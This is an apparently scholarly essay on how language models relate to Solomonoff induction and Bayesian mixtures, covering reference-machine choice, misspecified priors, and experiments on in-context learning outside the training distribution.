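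Another remedy is to train the network to minimise the average of each sequence's squared log loss, which gives more weight to a few very bad sequences. The approximation term then grows with the square root of η/w instead of η/w, so a figure of 10.7 million would become about 3,300. However, the limit now grows slowly with sequence length, and the Bayesian mixture is no longer the best predictor for this objective.

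### Testing language models on random programs

Networks trained on program output can thus predict some ordinary data. In an informal one-week project, a researcher tested the reverse, whether GPT-2 models trained only on web text could predict program output. The test used 10,000 binary sequences from a version of BrainPhoque's limited mixture, written as comma-separated digits. The researcher used only the models' probabilities for 0 and 1, rescaled to sum to 1.

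All the GPT-2 models did much better than the Markov baselines. A transformer trained on program output did best by a small margin, despite training for only about a tenth as long as the networks of Grau-Moya and colleagues. Larger GPT-2 models did not consistently do better than smaller ones. They seemed to have a slight advantage on long sequences, perhaps because they needed more symbols to identify the kind of data.

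The researcher ran the test to try to refute the claim that language models approximate Solomonoff's mixture. If the models had predicted program output badly, the claim would have been hard to defend. Good results are weaker evidence for it. Most random programs print simple repeating patterns, so a model that continues repetitions well can do well on the test without approximating a mixture over programs in general. Most of the sequences were also short, and the Markov baselines had learned from a separate set of samples. Bloem's Markov models learned from the same text that the network had in its context, which makes them harder to beat when each sequence has its own pattern. A more informative test would use newer models and only the rare programs with irregular output.

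### A proof that language models approximate M

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim to prove a connection between language models and Solomonoff induction. They compress a text with a language model, then combine the compressed text, the number of decoding steps and a random seed into a program that reproduces the text and continues it. They treat the model's parameters as part of the reference machine, so the parameters don't count toward the program's length.

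Adding up the weights of these programs over all seeds gives a new prior, M̄. The argument then has three steps:

- M̄(x) is at most M(x), because M also counts all the other programs that print x.
- Training lowers the model's loss, which shortens the compressed text and raises M̄(x) towards M(x).
- In a long context, the forecasts of M̄ are the language model's own forecasts, once they are rescaled to add up to 1.

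Wan and Mei conclude that the model's forecasts approximate those of M. But their argument doesn't bound the distance between M̄ and M, and it would work equally well for any computable predictor. If the Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture replaces the language model, M̄ is still below M, still rises as the predictor's loss falls, and still gives the same forecasts as the predictor it is built from. The argument would therefore imply that this mixture approximates M, which is false because the mixture never learns to predict an alternating sequence.

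The paper's formula makes the gap grow with the length of the text. It adds two bits to the compressed text for every symbol, so after 1,000 symbols M̄ is about 2,000 bits behind the language model. By dominance, M can never be more than a constant number of bits behind. Ordinary coding methods add only about two bits for the whole text, so using one would fix this step but not the more basic problem.

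The construction establishes only this constant limit on M's extra loss relative to every computable predictor. Putting the parameters into the reference machine makes the constant small, but only by choosing a machine that already contains the trained model. Sterkenburg objected to this freedom to choose the machine.

Wan and Mei also use their theory to recommend few-shot examples for which the model gives the correct answer a low probability. On spam detection, emotion recognition and news categorization, these examples improved accuracy more than examples with high-probability answers did, especially for smaller models. The advice may well be useful, but it doesn't depend on Solomonoff's theory. When a Bayesian mixture gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, seeing that answer can raise a task's weight by at most about 1%, whether the hypothesis class contains every program or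 only five concepts.

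## Choice of reference machine compared with choice of training text

Solomonoff's prior depends on a reference machine, and a learned prior depends on its training text. Neither theory specifies which machine or text to use. Changing the machine changes a source's weight by a bounded factor, though the bound can be enormous, whereas changing the text can reduce the weight to zero.

### How far a change of machine can move the forecasts

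Let U and V be two universal machines. Because U is universal, some string of bits makes it imitate V from then on. Placing this translator in front of any program for V gives a program for U with the same output, so

K_U(ν) ≤ K_V(ν) + length of the translator

A translator in the other direction gives the reverse inequality. The length of the longer translator is a constant c that limits the difference in K for every source. This result, the *invariance theorem*, means that changing the machine multiplies or divides 2^(−K) by at most 2^c, so no computable source loses all its weight.

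The effect of c depends on the length of the data. Consider a machine with these codes:

- The input 0 prints one 0 and then 1s forever.
- The input 10 prints two 0s and then 1s forever, and so on, up to an input of 99 ones and a zero, which prints a hundred 0s and then 1s forever.
- After an input of 100 ones, the machine passes the remaining bits to an ordinary universal machine.

This machine is universal, and its translator for the ordinary machine takes 100 bits. Suppose the data consist entirely of 0s. After the first 0, half of the remaining weight is on the program that switches to 1s at the next symbol. Another 0 rules out that program, and half of the weight left is on the program that switches one symbol later. The mixture therefore keeps giving another 0 a probability of 1/2 for about a hundred symbols, so it predicts no better than a coin toss throughout a 50-token prompt. Over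 a million symbols, the same 100 bits average out to only 0.0001 bits per symbol.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1955 with the word "grue", which describes emeralds that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. In a language where "grue" is a basic word, the rule "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green" is in English.

Few-shot tasks have the same problem. Suppose two tasks have equal weight on one machine, but on another machine the right task's code is 100 bits longer than the other's. If each five-token example gives 5 bits of evidence for the right task, ten examples give odds of 2⁵⁰ to one for it on the first machine and 2⁵⁰ to one against it on the second. On the second machine, the odds are even after twenty examples.

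The constant has no upper limit. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* describes a machine that prints a fixed string of a million random bits when the input is 0. If the input starts with 1, the machine passes the rest to a normal universal machine. This raises the string's probability from about 2^(−1,000,000) to more than 1/2. Müller's machine needs only one extra bit to simulate the normal one, but the normal machine needs about a million bits to simulate Müller's.

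Sterkenburg notes that the invariance theorem is reassuring only if one chooses the machines first. The difference in complexity per symbol between two fixed machines shrinks to zero as a sequence gets longer, but for a fixed sequence the difference can be arbitrarily large, depending on the machines. He adds that for any two versions of M there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. This happens with probability zero when a computable source generates the sequence, but that guarantee concerns the long run, and a prompt is short.

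Ordinary programming languages are less extreme. An interpreter for one language written in another might take 300 bytes, or 2,400 bits. Specifying 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes only 780 bits, so the invariance theorem gives no useful guarantee for a prompt of that length. But c is only an upper limit on the difference in program length. A program that reverses a word is short in most programming languages, and its length probably varies by far less than 2,400 bits. For familiar tasks, the choice between two ordinary languages matters less than this limit suggests.

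### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to remove the arbitrary choice by giving each machine a probability, on the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. Given random input, the normal machine is unlikely to imitate the one with the million-bit string, whereas that machine imitates the normal one half the time.

He turned this into a random walk over universal machines. The walk starts at any universal machine, which reads one random bit. The machine then processes the rest of its input as some machine would, possibly a different one, and the walk moves to that machine. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that bit. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would be a natural probability for that machine. Averaging over machines with these probabilities would give a prior that doesn't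 depend on any particular machine.

Müller shows that the walk doesn't settle by constructing an endless series of universal machines in which the i-th moves on to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). These probabilities approach 1 so fast that their product stays above 0.288, so a walk that enters at the first machine has at least a 28% chance of following the series forever and never returning. He compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

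Restricting the walk to a smaller set of machines can give stable probabilities. In Müller's example, every machine in the set reverts to one fixed machine whenever a certain string appears in its input. If that string is three bits long, the fixed machine gets at least an eighth of the total probability. But someone has to choose the fixed machine and the string, so the probabilities still depend on an arbitrary choice.

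Müller also gives a more general reason to expect failure. Any set of machines with stable probabilities can be altered so that every machine prints a million 0s wherever it would have printed a particular random string of that length, and vice versa. The machines still imitate one another exactly as before, so their probabilities stay the same. But the random string now has the probability that the 0s used to have, and nothing in the theory favours the original set over the altered one.

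Müller interprets such swaps as renaming the things that the strings describe. For example, physicists could encode the state of a gas by listing positions before velocities or the other way round, and a computable rule converts one encoding into the other. He concludes that every attempt to define complexity without a reference machine must fail, because any such attempt has to deal with renaming.

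That conclusion is convincing for any criterion that treats all computable encodings alike, but we can still choose a machine to suit a purpose. Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, considers priors based on the length of descriptions in a language, and imagines a language in which only fairies have short descriptions. Users of that language would start out nearly certain that fairies exist. The ideal language would have words for the real divisions in nature, but finding those divisions is one of the main aims of inquiry, so nobody can be required to know them beforehand. New scientific theories often bring a new language in which the world is simpler to describe.

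Pruss proposes using a language that suits human beings as communicators. He offers two reasons to expect this choice to lead to the truth: human nature may require people to place some trust in it, and a God who loves the truth may have created it. A plainer reason applies to predicting text, since people wrote most of it. A training corpus records in great detail what people find worth writing, so it can guide the choice of which sources should have short codes.

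### How far a change of training text can move the forecasts

Suppose a mixture ξ has the task weights of one training text and ξ′ has those of another. If no task's new weight is more than C times its old one, then ξ′(x) is at most C · ξ(x) for every text x. Taking logarithms,

loss of ξ on x ≤ loss of ξ′ on x + log C

If a task makes up one in a thousand training documents but half of all prompts, and no other task becomes more common, C is 500. The old mixture then loses at most 9 bits more than one with the right weights.

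If the new text contains a task that the old text lacks, no value of C is large enough. A mixture of two sources, one that prints only heads and one that alternates starting with heads, gives zero probability to a sequence that starts with tails. On such a sequence, the exact mixture has infinite loss at the first symbol and never recovers. The networks trained on five GINC concepts failed on new concepts in much the same way, although a real network never gives a probability of exactly zero.

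| Change | Increase in the penalty for a task |
|---|---|
| Its share of the training text falls from one in a thousand to one in a million | 10 bits |
| Change from an ordinary machine to the one with 100 extra codes | Up to about 100 bits |
| Change from one programming language to another, with a 300-byte interpreter | Up to 2,400 bits |
| Removal of the task from the training text | No limit |

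Changing the training text can therefore have a smaller effect than changing the reference machine, as long as the old and new texts contain the same tasks.

On a short prompt, a large finite penalty also has much the same effect as removing the task. Suppose a task's code on some machine takes 1,000 bits, and the code for guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens takes 20. Uniform guessing gives any 50-token prompt a probability of about 2^(−780). Even if the task predicts every token with certainty, its posterior weight after the prompt is below about 2^(−200). The positive weight helps only on longer texts, because the task's posterior weight doesn't exceed that of uniform guessing until about 63 tokens.

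### Changing machines with an imperfect predictor

These comparisons assume an exact mixture. Li and Teng work out the effect of changing machines for a trained predictor whose average log loss is within η bits of the mixture for the old machine. They average its squared error over all sources, weighted according to the new machine. The excess over the new machine's own mixture is of order

c + 4^c · η

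The second term has 4^c instead of 2^c because the weights have to add up to 1. Changing the machine can multiply 2^(−K) by 2^c for one source, and it can also change the total by a factor of up to 2^c. If the totals are similar for both machines, the factor is closer to 2^c. With η at a thousandth of a bit and constants ignored, the two terms are:

| c | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 5 | 1 |
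| 10 bits | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 bits | 20 | 1.1 billion |
| 100 bits | 100 | 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ |

For the exact mixture, η is zero, and a 100-bit change of machine affects the bound about as much as an extra 100 bits of description. For a trained network, the bound becomes useless long before the change reaches 100 bits. At 100 bits, η would have to be less than about 10^(−60) to keep the second term below 1. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of code, too few for almost any interpreter.

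Like Li and Teng's other bounds for rare tasks, this one describes the worst case. In practice, it means the invariance theorem doesn't carry over to networks. Someone who trains a network on the output of random programs can't assume the effect of the programming language will become negligible, because the language determines which programs are common enough in training for the network to learn them well.

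### A machine with a one-bit code for human text

Müller's construction also works with a whole mixture in place of one string. Let ξ_A be an author mixture that a program can sample from, and let U be an ordinary universal machine. Define a new machine V as follows:

- If the first input bit is 0, V uses the remaining bits to write a text drawn from ξ_A.
- If the first input bit is 1, V passes the remaining bits to U.

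With random input, each case has probability 1/2, so the universal mixture for V is

M_V(x) = ½ · ξ_A(x) + ½ · M_U(x)

On any text, M_V's loss is at most one bit more than the author mixture's. It is also at most one bit more than M_U's, so M_V still covers every computable source. On an ordinary machine, the corresponding limit for a language model trained on web text was roughly a trillion bits, the size of the compressed training text, and that constant is now part of the definition of V.

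The formula also describes a training corpus. If half the documents come from human authors and half from random programs run on U, their distribution is M_V. (In practice the programs would need a time limit.) Choosing a training text is then the same decision as choosing a reference machine, because changing the proportion of documents from each source changes the length of its code. If human authors supply nine documents in ten, the code for the author mixture takes 0.15 bits and the code for U takes 3.3 bits.

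According to Sterkenburg, every universal machine corresponds to some computable set of weights over Levin's class of sources, and every such set of weights corresponds to a machine. Choosing the machine therefore allows as much freedom as choosing the prior weights directly. This freedom lets any computable predictor pass for an approximation of M. For example, cutting off V's calculation after the code for ξ_A gives exactly the author mixture's forecasts.

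The loss from switching between U and V depends heavily on the direction. For a predictor trained on M_V, a change to M_U at most doubles any text's probability, so the exact mixture loses at most one bit. For a predictor trained on M_U, a change to M_V can multiply the probability of human text by about two to the power of a trillion. Adding random programs to human training text therefore protects a predictor with little loss, but training on random programs alone prepares it poorly for human text.

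Despite the one-bit guarantee, V needs a long code for a source that combines ordinary English with a new rule. Suppose a prompt is in ordinary English but follows a rule that takes 500 bits to describe and that no author in ξ_A would follow. V's code for the author mixture covers the English but not the rule. A program for U can describe the rule, but it must also contain its own model of English because it cannot use ξ_A. A better machine would let every program call the author mixture as a subroutine, so the new source would need a code of only about 500 bits.

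### Conditioning on the training text

One can keep U and condition its mixture on the training text D instead of building a new machine. The forecast for a prompt y is then M(Dy) / M(D). Programs that use the training text become relatively short because the text is already available as input.

The bound on M's future errors after a text already seen makes this precise. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, prove it with a source that behaves like M for the first ℓ symbols and then starts afresh. At the restart, it gives each source ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν | D)), where D is the text up to that point. A program for the combined source doesn't have to contain D, because it can take D from the data. It only has to specify where to restart, which takes about K(ℓ) bits. By dominance, after the text D,

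regret of M against ν on y ≤ K(ν | D) + K(ℓ) + a constant

Here ν can be any computable source for what comes next, whether or not it could have produced D.

For a training text of 300 billion tokens, K(ℓ) is at most about 76 bits, because specifying a whole number n takes no more than about 2 log n bits. The table compares this bound with the other options, ignoring constants. The author mixture in the table is a language model, and the code and random seed needed to train it from its text take 24,000 bits by the earlier estimate.

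| Prior | Limit on extra loss relative to the language model | Limit for English with a new 500-bit rule |
|---|---|---|
| M on an ordinary machine | 0.9 trillion bits | 0.9 trillion bits |
| M on V, with a one-bit code for the model | 1 bit | 0.9 trillion bits |
| M on a machine whose programs can also call the model | 1 bit | 500 bits |
| M on an ordinary machine, conditioned on the training text | 24,100 bits | 24,600 bits |

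Conditioning removes nearly all of the trillion bits without requiring a specially designed machine. The remaining bits are still too many for a useful guarantee on a short prompt, but M may do much better than its guarantee.

The term K(ℓ) is the extra loss from an unannounced change, like M's loss when a long run of heads ends. Chernov and colleagues prove a second bound that doesn't grow with the length of the text when the text is typical of the source and shows where the change occurs. Their example repeats a block of n zeros followed by a 1. After one block, the bound falls from K(n) to K(K(n)), because the 1 marks the end of the block. A marker at the end of a training corpus might similarly lower the bound for a prompt that follows it.

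Commenters on the informal test of GPT-2 models disagreed about whether conditioning on background knowledge is equivalent to switching reference machines. One thought that any machine could be expressed as a string of prior knowledge, and expected the reverse to hold. Another thought that neither could perfectly reproduce the other, and that switching machines was known not to be able to replace conditioning. One reason given was that conditioning can exclude programs, while every universal machine can run all of them.

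If a difference of a few bits is acceptable, each can replace the other:

- To replace conditioning by a new machine, choose a fraction q slightly below 1/M(D). The function q · M(Dy) is a semi-computable semimeasure, so some machine produces it from random bits. Give that machine a one-bit code, as in V. The new mixture then loses at most about one bit more than M conditioned on D. No general method can find a suitable q, but one always exists.
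- To replace a new machine by conditioning, let D be a text that describes the machine. A short program can then read the description and imitate the machine, so the extra loss is at most K(ℓ) plus a constant. Padding D to a round length keeps K(ℓ) small.

The argument about exclusion fails for a finite text. Conditioning eliminates every program that fails to print D, but for each of these, another program prints D and then behaves as the eliminated one would have. A task unconnected to the training text therefore keeps a positive weight, and the text raises the limit on its penalty by at most K(ℓ) (about 76 bits) plus a constant. An exact mixture over the same text's authors would give that task zero weight if none of those authors could have written it.

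## Prompts from a source outside the class

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) starts from the fact that a task with zero prior weight also has zero posterior weight, however many examples the prompt contains. Whether this matters for a particular prompt depends on in what sense the prompt is new.

Many new prompts come from a source that the class already contains. A biography of a chemist may be the first about that person, but it will resemble other biographies, so the usual limit on the extra loss still applies. The limit also applies to a coin with a bias of 0.6137 if the class covers every bias.

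Other prompts combine familiar parts in a new way, such as a recipe written as a legal contract. A class that lists whole tasks leaves this combination out, while a class that can join any form to any content gives it some weight.

A prompt may also come from a source that no member matches. The mixture then has to predict with members that are all wrong.

### The nearest member takes over

Suppose the mixture contains two coins with biases of 1/4 and 3/4, but the tosses come from a third coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Every head triples the odds on the 3/4 coin, and every tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the odds in favour of the 3/4 coin are 3²⁰ to one, or about 3.5 billion to one, even though it was not the coin tossed.

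In general, the posterior concentrates on the member with the smallest KL divergence from the true source. The 0.6 coin has a divergence of 0.078 bits per toss from the 3/4 coin and 0.395 from the 1/4 coin, so each toss adds 0.317 bits of evidence for the 3/4 coin on average. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) traces this result to a 1966 paper by Berk. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a version for models with infinitely many parameters and derives how fast the posterior concentrates.

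The cost has two parts. The mixture loses at most log(1/w(ν)) bits more than any member ν, and ν itself loses more than the truth. For independent draws from μ, this gives

expected extra loss after n symbols ≤ log(1/w(ν)) + n · KL(μ ‖ ν), for every member ν

The first part stays fixed, while the second grows with every symbol. For the 0.6 coin, the second part is 78 bits after 1,000 tosses and 780 after 10,000, while picking the nearer coin adds at most one bit. Jewson notes that more data reduce the prior's influence but generally do not correct a model that excludes the true distribution.

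Learning makes the forecasts worse here. The mixture starts by giving heads a probability of 0.5, which loses 0.029 bits per toss more than the true probability would. It ends up at 0.75, which loses 0.078 bits more. Its total loss is then about 1.05 bits per toss, compared with one bit if it had stayed at 0.5.

If the 3/4 coin were the true one, the mixture would lose about 0.81 bits per toss. A steady loss of 1.05 bits is therefore a sign that no member fits, which the odds of 3.5 billion to one don't show.

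"Nearest" means having the lowest log loss, and the task with the lowest log loss may not be the one that gets the most answers right. Suppose one task predicts nine of a prompt's ten answers with certainty but gives the tenth a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. It loses 100 bits, while a task that gives each of two possible answers a probability of 1/2 loses only 10. The posterior therefore favours the second task. Jewson describes the same sensitivity to outliers in ordinary statistics.

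### A simple pattern that no coin produces

The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … fits the two coins even less well, with 1 standing for heads. At every odd step the coins have equal weight, so the mixture gives 0 a probability of 0.5 and loses one bit. The 0 then shifts weight to the 1/4 coin, so the mixture gives the following 1 a probability of only 0.375 and loses 1.415 bits. The 1 makes the weights equal again, and the cycle repeats forever with an average loss of 1.21 bits per symbol.

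On BrainPhoque, the machine of Grau-Moya and colleagues, a program of only eight instructions produces this sequence: print, add one, open a loop, print, subtract one, print, add one, close the loop. The table compares the losses of several classes.

| Predictor | Total loss on 256 alternating symbols |
|---|---|
| Two coins | 309 bits |
| All coins (Krichevsky–Trofimov) | 260 bits |
| Blind guessing | 256 bits |
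| Context tree weighting | At most 12 bits |
| Mixture over BrainPhoque programs | At most 23 bits |

A wider class helps with a prompt only if it adds hypotheses that fit the prompt's pattern. Adding every possible bias hardly helps here, because the probability a coin assigns to a sequence doesn't depend on the order of its symbols. Context tree weighting has a lower limit than the far more general program mixture because its prior favours short contexts, and this pattern needs only one symbol of context.

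### When an average beats its members

A fixed blend of the two coins, with 70% of the weight on the 3/4 coin and 30% on the other, would match the 0.6 coin's bias exactly. Bayesian updating does not settle on this blend, because posterior weights measure how likely each member is to have produced the whole sequence. To learn the blend, the class would need a member in which one of the two coins is picked at random with these weights before every toss, which is equivalent to a coin of bias 0.6.

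The mixture can still do better on average than any single member, because the best member differs from sequence to sequence. On any particular sequence it cannot beat its best member, since a weighted average is never larger than its largest term. If someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times, each of the two coins loses on average about 207 bits more than the truth, and the mixture loses about 188 more. The posterior never converges in this case, because the two coins are equally far from the truth. It tends to concentrate on the coin that better fits the tosses so far, and shifts to the other when the balance of heads and tails reverses.

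*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a more troubling example in ordinary regression. The class contained polynomials of degree 0 to 50, each modeled with the same amount of noise at every input. In the data, about half the points lay exactly at (0, 0), and the rest had random inputs between −1 and 1 and outputs of pure noise around zero. The best member was the simplest, a flat line at zero, and had substantial prior weight. Yet as the data grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves, which predicted badly.

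The mixture did this because it improved the log loss. Each member has the same noise level at every input, but the real noise was zero at one input and large elsewhere. A mixture of many wiggly curves that pass close to (0, 0) and disagree elsewhere can approximate this pattern. If the noisy points have a variance of 1, the flat line does best with a variance of 0.5 at every input. A forecast with a variance of 0.01 at zero and 1 elsewhere would save about 1.5 bits per point. But the average of the wiggly curves predicts the output poorly, so the squared error is high.

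The mixture's guarantee on log loss therefore held, but the mixture failed on a different measure. The same could happen with a language model, since developers train it on log loss and researchers often test it on accuracy.

Grünwald and van Ommen propose raising each likelihood to a power below 1, so that the weights change more slowly. A power of about 0.4 worked well in their example. That power would not help with the 0.6 coin, where the odds after 100 tosses would be 3⁸ instead of 3²⁰ but would still grow without limit as the tosses continued.

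The example does not contradict the theorems about the nearest member, because it violates their conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) also gives examples in which the usual requirement, that the prior gives weight to sources close to the best one, is not enough. Grünwald and van Ommen say that more study is needed to determine whether such failures occur with real data. With a finite class and independent observations, such failures cannot occur if one member is strictly nearest and every member gives positive probability to everything that happens.

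### Functions outside the training mixture

Nobody can directly observe a trained network's hypothesis class, so researchers train networks on known families of functions and test them on others. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) did this with a 9.5-million-parameter transformer in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. Each prompt contained input-output pairs from one function, and the transformer had to predict the output for a new input.

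In one experiment, half the training functions were linear functions of 20 inputs, and the other half were linear functions of only two of those inputs. With 16 examples, the network did about as well on each family as a network trained on that family alone, so it lost almost no accuracy by having to weigh the two families against each other, as a finite mixture does.

Another network learned from straight lines and sine waves. It predicted both well, but when Yadlowsky and colleagues gave it the sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were erratic unless one of the two dominated. A network that had learned only from lines instead produced roughly the line of best fit, which is what the theory of the nearest member predicts for a class of noisy lines.

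The erratic predictions are also compatible with a fixed class. The training functions had no noise, so an exact mixture over lines and waves would rule out every member after a few points from the sum, and its forecast would be zero divided by zero. Training does not push a network toward any particular prediction on such a prompt.

The network also failed on prompts with small but nonzero probability. In a further test, the waves had an average frequency of 1, and the chance of a frequency above 5 was about one in 44 million. Yadlowsky and colleagues found that predictions started out good but deteriorated sharply as the functions became this rare. A rare frequency would add only a modest number of bits to an exact mixture's loss, so this failure comes from the network's approximation error, of the kind Li and Teng's bound allows.

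Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, got a much more encouraging result. Each of their tasks was a linear function with ten coefficients whose squares add to 1, so each task is a point on a sphere. They trained transformers on tasks within a certain angle of one fixed point and tested them on the rest of the sphere, using prompts of 50 examples.

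When the training region extended less than about 120° from its centre, the networks did well inside it and worse outside. Above that threshold, they did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost directly opposite the centre. With noisy outputs, the threshold rose to about 135°.

An exact Bayesian predictor for the training tasks could not do this. For a task directly opposite the centre of a 120° region, the nearest task in the region is 60° away, and using it would give an average squared error of 1, the same as always answering zero. The successful networks performed about as well as ordinary least squares, which is the Bayesian answer for a flat prior over all linear functions. Their effective prior was therefore wider than their training distribution, as Raventós and colleagues had found with a finite pool of tasks.

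A 120° region covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions, which leaves little to generalise to, but only 75% in three dimensions. The threshold was about the same in both cases, so the share of tasks covered does not explain it. The depth of the network made no difference to the threshold either.

The number of tasks mattered as well as their spread. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more networks on pools of 4 to 2,048 tasks. Networks trained on a few widely spread tasks failed even on new tasks from the training region. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow region generalised within it but not beyond. Only those trained on many tasks from a wide region did well everywhere.

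Similar thresholds appeared when the network had to classify inputs or learn a small nonlinear function. But generalisation still depends on the direction in which the new tasks differ from the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on linear tasks at right angles to all their training tasks. Those training tasks never required the network to use certain directions in the input, whereas even a narrow region on the full sphere includes tasks with some component in every direction.

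*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the loss of performance from a change of this kind grows at most in proportion to the distance between the training and test distributions over tasks. The error of the networks above Goddard and colleagues' threshold barely grew with the angle, which is far better than a limit of this form guarantees.

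### Prompts that break a rule

A prompt can also be impossible under the training distribution and still have a sensible continuation. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on artificial languages with two rules each. In one language, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. The test prompts broke the second rule. For example, "bbaab" has a b before an a, but adding one more a still satisfies the first rule.

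The table gives the share of completions that obeyed the rule that was still possible to follow. Chance means choosing every token at random.

| Language | Rule tested | Chance | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A b, then any string with an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 86% | 45% |
| Some b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 100% | 7% |
| Some a's, then as many b's | Equal numbers | 15% | 38% | 66% |
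| Nested brackets and parentheses | Brackets match and nest | 13% | 54% | 98% |
| Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 7% | 19% |
| Brackets and parentheses that may cross | Brackets match | 13% | 100% | 98% |

The transformer did poorly in the first two languages because it had not learned the rule to begin with. It followed the rule in only 39% and 16% of cases on ordinary prompts. The figures are averages over five runs and use the highest accuracies reached, so they are somewhat high. Even so, several networks clearly still followed one rule after the prompt had broken the other.

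A mixture over the training language alone cannot explain this, because it gives the prompt zero probability, so its forecast is again zero divided by zero. As with GINC, networks with similar losses behaved very differently. On the language of a's followed by an equal number of b's, the LSTM and another recurrent network, Mamba, had the same test loss of 0.019, and the transformer's was slightly worse at 0.022. On the broken prompts, the LSTM's accuracy was 38%, Mamba's was 30% and the transformer's was 66%.

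Mészáros and colleagues propose an ideal predictor for such prompts, based on Solomonoff's prior. Ordinary M gives every prompt positive probability, but it treats the training data and the prompt as one sequence. Their version separates the two. Each hypothesis is a complete set of next-symbol forecasts, including forecasts for prompts to which it assigns probability zero. Shorter programs start with more weight, and the training data update the weights, but the test prompt does not.

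Many hypotheses agree on every possible training string and differ only in what they predict after a prompt breaks a rule. Training data cannot separate them, so their relative weights never change. A program 10 bits shorter than another keeps an advantage of about a thousand to one. The effect of the reference machine on M fades as data accumulate, but its effect on predictions after a broken rule is permanent.

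Mészáros and colleagues show that a transformer first learned to put the a's before the b's and only later learned to make their numbers equal. They argue that the first rule is simpler and present this result as evidence of a preference for simplicity. The result fits their theory but supports it only weakly, because they do not calculate the complexity of either rule and a network can check the order of the letters without counting. The theory also does not predict the size of the accuracies, such as 66% in one language and 19% in a similar one. The experiment does establish that a class must contain more than the training sources to describe how these networks behave.

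### New tasks from familiar steps

New combinations of familiar operations are a more practical case. If a task has T steps with D possible operations at each, there are D^T possible tasks, or 100,000 for five steps and ten operations. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) argues that training on a number of tasks roughly proportional to D can be enough to generalise to all D^T, and confirms this in experiments. An unfavourable selection of training tasks can prevent this generalisation.

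A class of combinations can account for this result, but a list of complete tasks cannot, because nearly all the 100,000 tasks would be missing from it. Composition reduces the number of tasks needed in training, but not the evidence needed in the prompt to identify the task. Choosing one of ten operations five times takes 5 · log₂ 10, or about 17 bits, exactly as many as choosing from a list of 100,000 equally weighted tasks.

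A model that has learned the operations may also be unable to carry them out all at once. In the same work, transformers struggled with parity (deciding whether a chosen set of bits contains an even number of 1s) when they had to answer directly, but succeeded when they wrote out intermediate steps.

Tong and colleagues explain how splitting a task into steps avoids the problem of zero prior weight. If a model performs one familiar operation at a time and receives each result as input in the next prompt, it never has to recognise the complete task, so the class only has to contain the individual steps. The chance of error is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so 20 steps with a 1% error rate each could fail up to 20% of the time. Someone also has to supply the plan, since the theory does not cover finding it.

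Tong and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, using seven-digit addition as the new task. One plan broke it into six-digit addition, one-digit addition and multiplication by ten, and then combined the results. Another plan required further seven-digit additions along the way, and it did worse than answering directly. But they gave the model 10,000 extra training examples for each operation in the first plan and none for the seven-digit additions in the second. The comparison unsurprisingly shows that a plan with unreliable steps can make answers worse, but it is weaker evidence about the value of decomposition itself.

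### Invented tasks for large language models

Finding a new task for a large language model is harder, because its training text covers so much. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) generated tasks at random from a class of very simple machines. Each machine has three internal states, reads a string of a's, b's and c's, and outputs 0 or 1 after every letter. One such machine treats the letters as 0, 1 and 2, adds them up, and checks the remainder after division by three.

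In one test, the model received 30 letters and the outputs for the first 29, and had to give the last output. In another, it received 30 strings that a machine accepts and had to complete a new one. Gupta and colleagues compared the models with *n*-grams, which look for earlier occurrences of the last few symbols and copy what came next. They also included a brute-force method that tries every three-state machine, keeps those that fit the examples and takes a vote among them.

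| Method | Next output | String completion |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force over all machines | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| 6-gram | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Best language model on each test | 88.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| Simple baseline | 68.9% | 53.3% |

The brute-force method is a Bayesian mixture that gives roughly equal weight to each machine in a finite class. Gupta and colleagues count 78,786 of these machines, so picking one takes about 16 bits. The 29 outputs can provide up to 29 bits of evidence, so the prompt contains enough information for a predictor with the right class to pick out the machine.

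The language models could have failed because their effective prior gives these machines very little weight or because they did not carry out the inference. A further test with GPT-5 helps to separate these explanations. When GPT-5 reasoned step by step without any information about the machines, its accuracy on the next output stayed at 83.6%. When the prompt also explained that a three-state machine produced the outputs, accuracy rose to 96.7%, matching brute force. GPT-5 could evidently do the inference once it knew the class, so much of its difficulty was in identifying the class from examples alone.

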